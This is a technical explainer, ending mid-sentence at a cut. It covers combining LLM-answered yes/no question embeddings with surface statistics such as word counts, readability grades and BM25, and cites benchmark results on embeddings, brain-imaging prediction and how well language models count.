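# Combining natural-language questions with surface statistics in interpretable text representations

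## Questions, counts and opaque embeddings

A text representation is a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text. Search engines, spam filters, essay graders and much quantitative social science rely on such representations because statistical models can only work with numbers. In some representations, every number has a meaning a person can state, such as how many words the text has, how often "refund" occurs, or whether the writer mentions a place. In an opaque embedding, the numbers come from a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and nobody can say what any single number means. Opaque embeddings usually predict better, but in medicine, law and science, the people who act on a prediction often need the reason for it.

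A newer kind of text representation has a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answer a fixed list of yes/no questions about a text, and uses the answers as numbers. People can read the result, and it often predicts better than older readable representations. It still trails the best opaque embeddings on standard tasks, and it tends to lose exact properties of the wording, such as length or how often a phrase recurs, which a few lines of code can compute without error. Adding these properties to the answers takes almost no extra computation. Experiments need to show how much this narrows the gap with opaque embeddings and whether people can still read the combined representation.

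### One text, three vectors

Here is a short complaint from a commuter:

> My train was late again. The board said ten minutes, then twenty, then nothing. I was late for work again.

A question embedding is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) whose entries are a language model's answers to a fixed list of natural-language questions about a text. Suppose four questions ask whether the text mentions time, expresses frustration, includes dialogue, and describes a physical sensation. For the complaint, a competent model would answer yes, yes, no, no, which gives (1, 1, 0, 0). Three of the four questions are lightly reworded from Benara, Singh and colleagues' *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024). The model has to infer the frustration, since no word in the complaint names it. It also has to use context to rule out dialogue, because the word "said" occurs but its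 subject is a departure board. Yes/no answers are one type of LLM-scored feature, a wider class in which the model supplies a value for any named property, whether a yes/no, a category or a grade.

A surface statistic is a number that a fixed rule computes from the wording. The complaint has 20 words in 3 sentences, so its average sentence length is 6.67 words, and its 25 syllables come to 1.25 per word. Those two averages are all the input that the Flesch-Kincaid grade needs. It is a readability formula, an estimate of reading difficulty from sentence length and word length, and it goes back to Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, who worked for the US Navy:

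grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade level. For the complaint it is 2.60 + 14.75 − 15.59 = 1.76, so a second-grader should be able to read it. Grades can be negative. *Green Eggs and Ham* scores −1.3, according to Wikipedia's *Flesch–Kincaid readability tests*. With the counts of two phrases, "was late" (2) and "late again" (1), the complaint's surface statistics are (20, 6.67, 1.76, 2, 1).

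Both phrases are n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or characters; here n is 2. A bag of words is a vector of word counts that ignores word order. The complaint's vector has a 2 for "was", "late", "again" and "then", a 1 for twelve other words, and a 0 for the rest of the vocabulary. TF-IDF weights the counts so that words rare in the collection count more. In its usual form, it multiplies each count by log(N/d), where N is the number of texts in the collection and d is the number that contain the word. In a file of 1,000 complaints about trains, "train" might occur in 900 texts and "board" in 10, and with natural logarithms their weights would be 0.11 and 4.61. Each entry is easy to read, but a whole vector is too long to read. For a collection of about 5,200 documents, Benara and colleagues needed 27,677 entries for single words and 444,403 for three-word runs.

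An opaque embedding of the complaint might begin (0.021, −0.137, 0.064, …) and continue for a thousand entries. These numbers are invented, but real ones look similar. The entries are useful when taken together, because texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

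The same commuter might write to head office, "Delays on my line made me miss the start of my shift for the second time this week, and the station display was no help whatsoever." The answers to all four questions stay the same, but the surface statistics change to (26, 26, 9.53, 0, 0), with the reading level rising from second grade to ninth. Shuffling the words within each sentence of the first complaint produces the opposite failure. The meaning is lost, but the word count, sentence length, grade and bag of words don't change.

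### Building a question embedding

The hard part is choosing the questions. In QA-Emb, the method that Benara and colleagues proposed, a good list is one from which a linear regression can predict the target with little error. Write v_Q(x) for the vector of 0s and 1s that a list Q produces for the text x. The aim is to find the Q that minimises, with the best coefficients θ for that list,

Σᵢ ‖Yᵢ − θᵀv_Q(Xᵢ)‖ + λ‖θ‖₂

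where the Xᵢ are the texts, the Yᵢ are the measurements to predict, and λ sets the price of large coefficients. No algorithm can search the space of all English questions for that minimum, so the researchers took a shortcut. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write questions in bulk. Their six prompts asked for semantic properties of sentences, for questions suited to first-person stories, for properties that might matter to brain activity given the neuroscience literature, and for questions modelled on sentences from the data. The haul was 674 questions.

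The researchers then pruned the questions with an elastic net, a linear regression whose penalty pushes the coefficients of redundant or useless features to exactly zero. They discarded every question with a zero coefficient and refitted the rest with ridge regression, whose penalty only shrinks coefficients. A stronger elastic net penalty leaves fewer questions. The list they published in full has 29. The heaviest weight is on whether the sentence expresses scepticism or disbelief, followed by dialogue and then relationships between people. Two questions near the bottom, on whether the sentence "mentions" or "references" a specific location, differ only in that verb, so the pruning left in at least one duplicate. Several questions concern form more than content, such as those on proper nouns, numerical information, conditional clauses and grammatical complexity. A parser or a short script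 could approximate most of these fairly well.

The entries in the embedding are accurate only if the model answers the questions correctly. On 54 yes/no classification datasets, the models that Benara and colleagues tried were fairly accurate on average, but they did little better than chance at judging whether a text was about mathematics research. The contrasting texts came from fields such as chemistry, which also use numbers and notation, and the models answered yes for most of them. The method also needs a separate model call for each question about each text. To reduce the number of calls, the researchers trained a much smaller network, RoBERTa, to answer all 674 questions in a single pass. Its answers matched the large model's 88.5% of the time, and brain predictions based on them were only slightly worse (an average correlation of 0.111 against 0.114).

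Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, found questions written in this way too generic. The answer to many of them was yes for so many texts that they did little to tell the texts apart. Their own method, CQG-MBQA, encodes a large corpus with an opaque embedding model and clusters the vectors into groups of similar meaning. For each cluster, it gives the language model some member texts, some texts from neighbouring clusters and some from more distant ones, and has it write questions whose answer is yes for the members and no for all the others. In the researchers' example, "Does it live in water?" fails to single out whales and dolphins because sharks also live in water, and "Is it a mammal?" fails because giraffes are also mammals, but a question about echolocation works.

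The language model does not always follow the instruction, so each question goes through a test on fresh texts:

quality = (share of yes answers inside the cluster) − (share of yes answers outside it)

A question answered yes for four of five texts inside a cluster and one of five outside it scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The procedure keeps the best questions from each cluster and drops any that closely resemble one already kept. Thousands remain, which makes it prohibitively expensive to have a language model answer them all for a large collection. Sun and colleagues estimated that putting 10,000 questions to the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, a standard search collection, would cost $244,551 even with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini. Instead, they had the language model answer each question for about a thousand texts, then trained a small classifier per question to predict the answer from a text's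 opaque embedding. The classifiers match the language model's answers 96% of the time and reduce the cost for MS MARCO to $41.

In its original form, QA-Emb has a language model read the text to answer each question, whereas CQG-MBQA calculates each answer from an opaque vector. CQG-MBQA's answers therefore cannot contain information about the text that the vector lacks. If the encoder has lost the exact length of a text, for example, asking more questions cannot recover it. A surface statistic avoids this limit because it is computed directly from the text. The predicted answers may also carry information beyond what the questions name, a problem known as leakage.

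### How far questions alone fall short

Benara and colleagues tested QA-Emb on brain imaging data. Three people had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. For each word of a story, the researchers turned the ten words leading up to that point into a vector. They then fitted ridge regressions to predict the responses of about 100,000 small brain regions from these vectors. To test the regressions, they predicted responses to two stories not used in the fitting and correlated the predictions with the measured responses.

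The average correlation was 0.116, which is 26% above Eng1000, an older interpretable baseline whose 985 entries each record a word's co-occurrence with another word. It is also 5% above BERT, an opaque model from 2018, and 7% below the best of LLaMA, Meta's family of open language models. These percentages imply correlations of about 0.092 for Eng1000 and 0.125 for LLaMA, so the opaque LLaMA embedding's lead over the question embedding was about 0.009. Most of the predictive power came from a few questions. For one listener, 29 questions reached a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all of Eng1000.

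This result dates from 2024, and a later paper reports a different ranking. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, started from 606 questions and kept 35. Those 35 scored 0.097, 13.9% above Eng1000, and beat LLaMA by an average of 12.0% over eight listeners. (Eng1000's score fell from roughly 0.092 to 0.085 between the two papers, so their absolute scores are not comparable.) The reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026) was not persuaded that the order had really flipped. LLaMA clearly won for one of the three original listeners, and for another the questions' advantage vanished once the comparison covered all voxels, the small regions of the scan. The ten-word window also handicapped LLaMA, which can use longer context. The 43% improvement the paper reported with little training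 data looked like a rise in correlation from about 0.015 to about 0.025.

In the newest brain data, opaque embeddings again predict better than interpretable features. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had four open language models rate words in context on 65 properties, from brightness to pleasantness, on a scale from 0 to 6. In seven listeners, these ratings predicted activity across the whole brain about as well as the 35 questions did, and contextual embeddings from Llama-2 7B predicted it better than the ratings. The embeddings did better even though the regressions were trained on only nine stories, which is in tension with the claim of Singh and colleagues that a short list of questions gains most when data are scarce.

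On standard language tasks, results are more consistent and the gap is wider. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, rebuilt CQG-MBQA and added a version in which broad questions branch into specific ones. They tested both on three tasks: ranking sentence pairs by similarity (scored by rank correlation with human ratings), grouping texts by topic (scored by agreement with known labels) and search (scored by how high relevant documents rank in the first ten results). Each score is an average over several datasets, with 100 being perfect.

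| Representation | Similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best opaque embedding | 85.93 | 43.07 | 58.03 |
| CQG-MBQA, rebuilt (16,419 questions) | 79.28 | 38.16 | 30.93 |
| Hierarchical questions, finest level (13,914) | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| QA-Emb's way of writing questions, predicted answers | 65.20 | 29.02 | 17.18 |
| Bag of words over word fragments | 56.22 | 10.61 | 23.95 |
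| BM25 | not applicable | not applicable | 43.23 |

Oda and colleagues took the opaque scores from the 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues, so the gap to a current opaque model is probably larger than the table suggests. Even against these older scores, questions trail by 5 to 7 points on similarity and clustering and by 26 on search. On search, they also fall well behind BM25, a standard score based on weighted word matches and document length that uses no neural network. More questions of the same sort are unlikely to help much. In the hierarchical version, going from 861 to 3,462 questions raised the similarity score from 74.28 to 78.77, but quadrupling the list again added only half a point. Either the opaque vector holds something that yes/no answers cannot express, or the small classifiers lose it. The BM25 score suggests that, at least in search, part of what is missing is information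 about which words occur.

### Joining answers and counts

The hybrid representation sets the two readable vectors end to end:

h(x) = [q(x); s(x)]

Here q(x) is the question embedding of text x, or a set of LLM-scored features, and s(x) is the vector of the text's surface statistics. For the first complaint, h(x) is (1, 1, 0, 0, 20, 6.67, 1.76, 2, 1). A regression, classifier or similarity measure can use these nine numbers unchanged, but it will usually perform badly.

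Because the features have different units, the surface statistics can outweigh the question answers. In the squared distance between the two complaints, the question block contributes 0 because all four answers agree, and it would have contributed only 4 if all four had differed. The surface block contributes 475, of which 374 comes from average sentence length alone. The answers would therefore hardly affect a similarity search over raw hybrids. Units also affect ridge regression, though less visibly. Ridge regression penalizes large coefficients, and the size of a coefficient depends on the unit of its feature. If length is measured in thousands of words instead of words, the same relationship needs a coefficient a thousand times larger, which the penalty will shrink heavily. The usual fix is to subtract each statistic's mean and divide by its standard deviation, computing both from the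 training texts only so that no information from the test set leaks in. Word counts and phrase counts have long right tails, so taking log(1 + count) first keeps one very long document from setting the scale for all the others.

Rescaling puts single features on an equal footing. The blocks can still differ greatly in size and in how much of their content is noise. Five surface statistics might sit beside 14,000 questions, or 29 questions beside a bag of words with 27,677 entries. A single penalty strong enough to control the crowded block may flatten the few useful coefficients in the other, and a penalty gentle enough for the small block lets the large one fit noise. Giving each block its own penalty avoids the compromise:

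minimise ‖y − Qβ − Sγ‖² + λ_q‖β‖² + λ_s‖γ‖²

Q and S are now the matrices of answers and surface statistics for all training texts, and β and γ are their coefficients. Cross-validation on the training texts picks λ_q and λ_s. This is banded ridge regression, which the reviewer in *Open reviews* recommended for fitting the 35 questions and LLaMA's embeddings jointly. Multiplying a whole block by c has the same effect as dividing its penalty by c². A researcher who standardises every feature and then applies one penalty has therefore chosen a relative weight for the blocks, perhaps without meaning to. A poor result for the hybrid may reflect that choice and be weak evidence about the features.

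### Gap closed, and two controls

To compare cases with different tasks and scores, it helps to express the hybrid's gain as a share of the lead it was meant to recover:

gap closed = (hybrid − questions) ÷ (opaque − questions)

Each term is a test score on the same data. A value of 0 means that the surface statistics added nothing, 1 means that the hybrid matched the opaque embedding, and a value above 1 means that the hybrid outperformed it.

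When the opaque embedding's lead over questions alone is small, the ratio is unreliable and the raw scores are more informative. In the brain-imaging test, questions alone scored 0.116 and LLaMA scored 0.125, so a hypothetical hybrid scoring 0.120 would close 44% of the gap. But Benara and colleagues also list LLaMA's scores for each setting, and the best single setting for all three listeners scored 0.121. Measured against that score, the same hybrid would close 80% of the gap. Against BERT, which scored 0.111, the denominator is negative and the ratio would be −80%, even though the hybrid would beat both BERT and questions alone. Changing only the number of time-delayed copies of the features in the regression lowered one LLaMA layer's score from 0.121 to 0.096, a much larger difference than the hybrid's gain of 0.004 over questions alone.

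Even when opaque embeddings have a wide lead, the share of the gap that a method closes depends on the task and on which opaque embedding sets the standard. Oda and colleagues report no scores for a hybrid, but their scores can be used to calculate how much of the gap closes when better questions are used, by moving from QA-Emb's way of writing them to the rebuilt CQG-MBQA. The share is 68% on similarity, 65% on clustering and 34% on search. If the standard for similarity is a recent version of Sentence-BERT, a widely used model that scores 80.02, instead of the best opaque embedding, the 68% becomes 95%. The choice of metric can matter as much within a single task. A hybrid may rank texts better without changing the share of correct labels, because few predictions cross the cut-off. Word counts also have plenty of room to look useful in a hybrid when the list of questions is weak, and better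 questions would remove some of that room.

Interpreting a high share of the gap closed requires two further scores. The first is the score for surface statistics alone. If word count by itself predicts nearly as well as the hybrid, the gap has closed because the task rewards length, and the questions add little. The second is the score for the opaque embedding plus the same surface statistics. Opaque embeddings can also lose exact wording, so a fair comparison adds the statistics to both. For example, if questions score 0.70, the hybrid 0.78 and the opaque embedding 0.80, the hybrid has closed 80% of the gap. If adding the counts raises the opaque embedding to 0.87, the hybrid has closed only 47% of the gap to this stronger baseline.

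Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison, using sound instead of spelling. For recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, they combined the answers to their 35 questions with low-level audio features, and the combined model roughly matched an opaque embedding from GPT-2 XL at many time lags, so by the ratio the gap was nearly closed. The reviewer in *Open reviews* found from the separate curves that the questions alone were among the weakest models tested, which means that the audio features accounted for much of the combined model's performance. Adding the same audio features to LLaMA's embedding improved it only slightly, and LLaMA with audio still outperformed the questions with audio.

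Variance partitioning shows in more detail how much each block of features contributes. The variance that the joint model explains beyond the questions alone is unique to the surface statistics, the variance it explains beyond the surface statistics alone is unique to the questions, and the rest of the explained variance is shared. Kolling and colleagues applied the method to brain data, using a small block of grammatical measurements as a control (parts of speech, the distance between linked words and the depth of the parse tree). In two regions associated with meaning, the 35 questions shared more of their predictive variance with grammar than the 65 graded properties did, and had less unique variance. Readable features that look semantic can therefore overlap with features of form, and counts added to them will partly repeat information they already contain. The control block did not include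 word-level statistics, which Kolling and colleagues list among the tests still to run.

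## Why not simply ask the model about length and word counts?

A hybrid asks a language model questions but computes length and word counts separately, because language models often get these counts wrong and yes/no answers are a clumsy way to store a number. Adding questions such as "Is the text longer than 200 words?" to the model's list would be simpler, since it would require only one procedure. Every entry would also be a yes or a no, which would avoid concerns about units and separate penalties.

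### The arithmetic of threshold questions

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, and less when one answer is more likely than the other. Asking whether a text has more than 200 words splits a collection into only two groups, so a 210-word text and a 490-word text get the same entry. In general, k questions with different thresholds divide length into k + 1 ranges. Placing texts of up to 500 words in ranges of 10 therefore takes 49 questions, and guessing the middle of the range still misses the true length by 2.5 words on average. Finding the exact length would take 499 questions, while a word counter gives it in one entry.

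Most of the 49 answers are redundant, because a text longer than 300 words is also longer than 290. Telling 50 ranges apart requires only log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, so six yes-or-no questions could do it in principle. Each would have to give one binary digit of the range's position in the list. One of them would read "Is the word count between 11 and 20, or 31 and 40, or 51 and 60, and so on?" Few people would want this question in a readable representation, and nobody could answer it without counting the words first.

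In a linear regression, a single word-count entry can only raise or lower the prediction along a straight line. Threshold entries are more flexible because each has its own coefficient, so the regression could fit a benefit from essay length that stops at 300 words. But a program can compute threshold entries from the word count, without a language model. In the original form of QA-Emb, 49 extra questions require 49 extra model calls per text, and average sentence length or the count of a phrase would each need its own thresholds.

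Rough judgement is good enough for some of these questions. A model doesn't need to count the words in a 600-word text to judge it longer than 200 words. Mistakes will cluster at thresholds close to the text's actual length. For example, a model that mistakes a 250-word text for a 280-word one will answer three of the 49 questions wrongly. If each question goes to the model separately, its answers may also contradict one another. It could answer that a text is longer than 260 words but not longer than 250.

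### How well language models count

A language model receives text as a series of identification numbers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, and replaces each with its number. The model has to learn from its training which letters a token contains, and its input includes no word count.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested whether models could count how often a letter appears in a single word. They gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer, so the models could not work it out in steps. Across the 10,000 test items, the letter appeared once, twice or three times equally often, so random guessing would score 33%. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters, which is small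 by current standards. Their accuracy was close to 33%, and most of the versions trained to follow instructions reached only about 40%. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

The failure occurred late in the computation. A linear classifier trained on the models' internal activations at the end of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, but the final layers then moved probability towards the habitual answer. Some of that accuracy may reflect word length, since a short word can hardly contain the same letter three times. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports this flaw in the first version of its counting test. In a rebuilt version that matched words for length and repeated letters, 14 of 16 models still showed a count signal beyond what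 the word alone would predict. A question embedding records only the answer, so it does not benefit from that signal.

The most direct evidence for whole texts comes from *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote 1,000 summaries of US government reports, with target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens. Each model was then given its own summaries and asked to estimate their length. The estimates were good for short summaries and became steadily worse as length increased, whether length was measured in tokens, words or sentences. A length feature obtained this way would be least accurate for the longest texts.

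Newer models are much better at short inputs. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could count the characters in a single word or random string. Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters were right 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on how the tokenizer split the word. Without step-by-step reasoning, the tested models were right for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, but for only 46.2% of those that took six or more. Checking whether a word contains a given letter was easier, and several models were almost always right. This accuracy did not carry over to documents of 200 to 500 words, where the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time when asked for the text between two given character positions.

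Results for lists are similarly uneven. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items without error. But in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model counted short lists of everyday words correctly no more than 25% of the time at some odd lengths.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) reports the broadest test, which includes recent commercial models. It asked 205 models to count the identical items in a row without using tools. Each model's limit was the length beyond which it no longer usually gave the exact count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Accuracy fell sharply within a narrow range of lengths, and the wrong answers beyond it were often round numbers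 or off by exactly 100. Changing the separator from a comma to a section sign (§) cut one frontier model's limit from 89 to 19. Across 77 models with optional step-by-step reasoning, turning it on multiplied the number of tokens by 224 but left the median limit unchanged.

These limits are probably too pessimistic for counting words in ordinary prose. A model that reasons in writing can number the distinct words of a sentence as it goes, whereas identical items make it hard to keep track of position. Another of Dai and Fan's experiments is closer to counting a recurring phrase, such as every "was late" in a long complaint. They scattered a target item among distractors and had six open models state immediately how often it occurred. Only 10% to 48% of answers were exact, though the same models handled these counts well when all the items were identical.

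A readability formula requires several counts and some arithmetic. *Language Complexity Measurement as a Noisy Zero-Shot Proxy for Evaluating LLM Performance* (Moell and Boye, 2025) tested six models on LIX, a Swedish readability index that adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words longer than six letters. The models received the formula and had to apply it to paragraphs from 345 student essays, showing their calculations. Compared with a script's results, their average error ranged from 7.4 points for OpenAI's o1-mini to 20.9 for an early Llama 70B. A LIX below 30 means an easy text and one above 50 an advanced text, so an error of 20.9 points could move a text from easy to advanced. The models date from 2024 and the stronger ones made smaller errors, so current models should do better, but they would still only approximate what a few lines of code can calculate exactly.

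### When the model runs code

Many current systems let a language model write and run a short program, so they can report an exact word count. The program computes this count without using the model's judgment, so it is still a surface statistic, and computing it directly would take fewer steps.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the code makes. Each of its 820 test cases paired a text with a list of requirements, some countable (a word count, a required keyword) and some not (topic, tone). The model had to decide whether the text met the requirements, a task similar to the threshold question. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 69.1% when it judged each text as a whole, wrongly approving 347 texts and wrongly rejecting only two. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect judge scores 100%. Judging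 the requirements one at a time and combining the verdicts by formal logic raised the score to 84.0%. When the model instead wrote code to check the countable requirements, it scored 94.8%. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1, on its own, tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them.

Having a model pass the text to a checking program can also introduce errors. In all 23 cases where the full system still approved a faulty text, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while passing it to the program, which then correctly measured the altered version. Running the counter directly on the stored text prevents this.

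Other developers also do the counting outside the model. Xiao and colleagues gave their models an external counter that inserted the running length after each sentence. With the counter, Qwen3-8B's average error when summarizing reports to a target word count fell from 61 words to 21. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), the model only writes and edits reading passages, while ordinary code measures their length and readability and decides whether to accept them. The paper argues that having a model check its own output adds a second unreliable step to the first.

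### Accessibility and grammar, judged and computed

Accuracy is only half of the matter, because a less exact feature may still predict better. Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, compared judged and computed features on the same texts. They took 2,000 abstracts of articles from Czech research institutions, which expert panels had graded from 1 (world-class) to 5 (mediocre). Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, rated the accessibility of each abstract as low, medium or high and marked whether it contained grammatical errors. For comparison, the researchers ran a rule-based grammar checker, LanguageTool, and computed the SMOG index, a readability formula that estimates the level of education a reader needs:

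SMOG = 1.043 × √(30 × polysyllabic words ÷ sentences) + 3.1291

Polysyllabic words have three or more syllables. The commuter's first complaint has none, so it scores 3.1. The letter to head office has one, "whatsoever", in its single sentence, so it scores 8.8. SMOG doesn't measure whether the sentences make sense or come in a helpful order.

The signs of the correlations are easy to misread because lower grade numbers are better and higher SMOG scores mean harder texts.

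| Feature | A higher value means | Correlation with grade number | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility, judged by Llama 2 | easier to understand | −0.06 | easier abstracts got very slightly better grades |
| SMOG index | harder to read | −0.199 | harder abstracts got better grades |
| Grammar, judged by Llama 2 | contains errors | 0.218 | abstracts marked as faulty got worse grades |
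| Grammar, LanguageTool | errors flagged | −0.004 | no relation |

Accessibility and SMOG had a weak positive correlation of 0.115. If they measured the same thing, the correlation would be strongly negative, because accessibility rises as text gets easier and SMOG rises as it gets harder. Balek and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the prompt, which told the model to consider how clearly the abstract made its main points, while SMOG counts only long words. The two grammar features were also weakly correlated, at 0.141.

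All of these relationships are weak. SMOG accounts for about 4% of the variation in grades and the model's grammar judgement for just under 5%. But in a sample of 2,000, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond ±0.044, so both associations are real. In the same data, being a biological sciences abstract was more strongly associated with grade than most other features were, and biology uses many long words. SMOG may therefore reflect the field more than the difficulty of the prose. The model's grammar mark may include a general impression of polish, which would be a form of leakage. LanguageTool applies fixed rules, which may wrongly flag technical vocabulary as errors.

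The comparison does not show that either method is better in general. A program can compute word count, phrase frequency or SMOG exactly from its definition, so a model's estimate adds nothing. There is no such definition for whether an abstract makes its point clearly. For grammar, the judgement of a rather weak model had some predictive value here and the rule-based tool had none, even though grammar seems to be a matter of rules. "Readability" covers both kinds of property. The two measurements of it barely overlap, so a hybrid can include both, provided that their labels make the difference clear.

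Results can suffer whether a property is wrongly assigned to code or to the model. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, the small model GPT-4o-mini had to decide which requirements to check by code. In 508 of the 820 cases, it misclassified at least one requirement. For instance, it tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". It scored 37.3% with code and 66.6% when it judged everything itself.

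### A division of labour in practice

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, built a representation that divides the work roughly this way to study which properties of a question make a language model more likely to answer it falsely. For each of 369,837 questions from 13 public datasets, GPT-4o labeled 17 yes/no features, such as whether the question lacks specificity, has a retrievable answer or has a clear purpose. A parser, which works out the grammatical structure of sentences, provided the number of clauses and two measures of how deeply they nest, and a tokenizer counted the tokens.

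To measure risk, the researchers had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question and scored the answers mainly with a model as judge. They classed a question as safe if no answers were wrong, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were. They then used ordinal logistic regression, which predicts ordered categories, to relate the features to these levels. Lack of specificity multiplied the odds of a higher risk level by 2.38, and having a retrievable answer multiplied them by 0.33. A simple counting rule could not supply either property.

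Watson and colleagues define clause complexity as the presence of several subordinate clauses, and they measured it with both a yes/no answer from GPT-4o and a count from the parser. A yes from GPT-4o was associated with more risk (coefficient +0.568), but a higher count from the parser was associated with less (−0.262). Regressions can produce opposite signs when two features overlap, but here the simple correlations with risk also have opposite signs (0.155 and −0.272), so the two features cannot be measuring the same thing. GPT-4o may have answered yes when a question seemed convoluted, regardless of how many clauses it had.

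The parser's clause count rises with length, and both appear to lower risk when the regression pools all the questions. But among questions that call for a free-form answer without a supporting passage, risk rises with length. Questions that come with a passage containing the answer are rarely risky at any length. The apparent benefit of length, and probably of extra clauses, therefore seems to come at least partly from the mixture of tasks. An exact count can mislead as easily as a model's estimate if a reader treats its coefficient as an effect.

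Watson and colleagues could have computed more of their features without GPT-4o. They asked it whether a question used negation, superlatives or rare words, but a list of negative words, a part-of-speech tagger and a word-frequency table would cover most of these cases. All three features had fairly small coefficients, and it is impossible to tell from GPT-4o's answers alone whether the properties matter little or GPT-4o detected them poorly.

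## Search: adding question answers to word matching

Question embeddings are further behind opaque embeddings on search than on similarity or clustering, and on average they also score lower on search than BM25, which only matches words. Benara and colleagues combined BM25 with the answers to 2,000 questions, and the hybrid ranked documents slightly better than BM25 alone.

### How BM25 scores a document

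A search system sorts the documents in a collection by how well each one fits a query. BM25 adds up one term for every query word that occurs in the document. In a common version, the score is

score = Σ idf × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L ÷ A))

idf = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length in words and A is the average length in the collection. N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. The constants k₁ and b are often set to 1.2 and 0.75. BM25 dates from the 1990s, but recent papers such as *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) usually credit the formula to a 2009 survey by Robertson and Zaragoza.

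Suppose someone searches for "train late board" in a file of 1,000 complaints that average 40 words each. The commuter's first complaint has 20 words and contains all three query words.

| Query word | Complaints containing it | idf | Times in this complaint | Rest of the term | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | 900 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.26 | 0.13 |
| late | 500 | 0.69 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.11 |
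| board | 10 | 4.56 | 1 | 1.26 | 5.73 |

The total is 6.97, and 82% of it comes from the rare word "board". Each repetition of a word adds less than the last. The second "late" raises the next-to-last column from 1.26 to 1.60, and no number of repetitions could raise it above 2.2. A word also counts for less in a longer document, because longer documents contain more words by chance. If the complaint had 80 words, a single occurrence would count for 0.71 instead of 1.26.

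The commuter's letter to head office describes the same kind of trouble, but it uses "delays", "line" and "station display" where the complaint uses "late", "train" and "board". Its BM25 score is zero. *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026) describes missing paraphrases as a typical failure of BM25, and returning passages that are close in meaning but off topic as a typical failure of opaque embeddings. The four example questions have the same answers for both of the commuter's texts, so their question embeddings would match perfectly.

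### What questions miss and what they add

Many unrelated texts would also be close matches in a question embedding. Oda and colleagues show the answers for a query and passage from MS MARCO. The query is "what level is blood pressure too low", and the passage explains that readings of 90/60 are normal for many people and that doctors treat low blood pressure only when it causes symptoms. The questions answered yes for both texts include whether the information relates to health, whether the context is clinical or educational, and whether the text is meant to explain something. Thousands of other health passages would get the same answers. Both texts also contain the words "blood", "pressure", "low" and "level", which narrow the search much further.

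Names and numbers are even harder to cover with a fixed list of questions. For the search "refund 07:42 Leeds", the answers can show that a complaint mentions money, a time and a place, but so do most refund complaints. To identify this train, the list would need questions about Leeds and 07:42, as well as similar questions for every other station and departure time. BM25 doesn't need such a list because it already has an entry for every word in the collection.

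Questions should be most useful for recognizing paraphrases and identifying the kind of answer the searcher wants. Benara and colleagues checked their models' answers on 54 classification datasets, some of which involve deciding whether a question seeks a quantity, a location or a person. This information could help a search engine give more weight to passages that contain a number when the query begins with "how many", even if they contain neither word.

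However, comparing answers to the same question does not capture this relationship well, because the searcher is asking for a quantity that a good passage states. In the blood pressure example, one question was "Is there mention of commonly accepted blood pressure thresholds?" The answer was yes for the passage but no for the query, because the searcher was asking for the threshold. The question that best describes why the passage is useful therefore counted as a mismatch. Questions about a shared subject avoid this problem, and so would paired questions, with one written for queries and the other for documents.

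### The experiment with BM25

Benara and colleagues drew 4,000 random queries from MS MARCO and collected the 5,210 documents marked as relevant to them. They used 1,000 queries for training and 3,000 for testing. GPT-4 wrote the 2,000 questions from its general knowledge of what people search for. A simple text substitution then adapted each question to documents, so that "Is this query related to a specific timeframe?" became a question about "this text". LLaMA-3 8B answered every question for every query and document, producing 18.4 million answers. On the 54 classification datasets, the same model had been right about 80% of the time, and GPT-4 about 82%.

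The questions are not equally useful, so the researchers learned one weight for each. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the answers to question i for a query and a document, and wᵢ is its weight, their cosine similarity is

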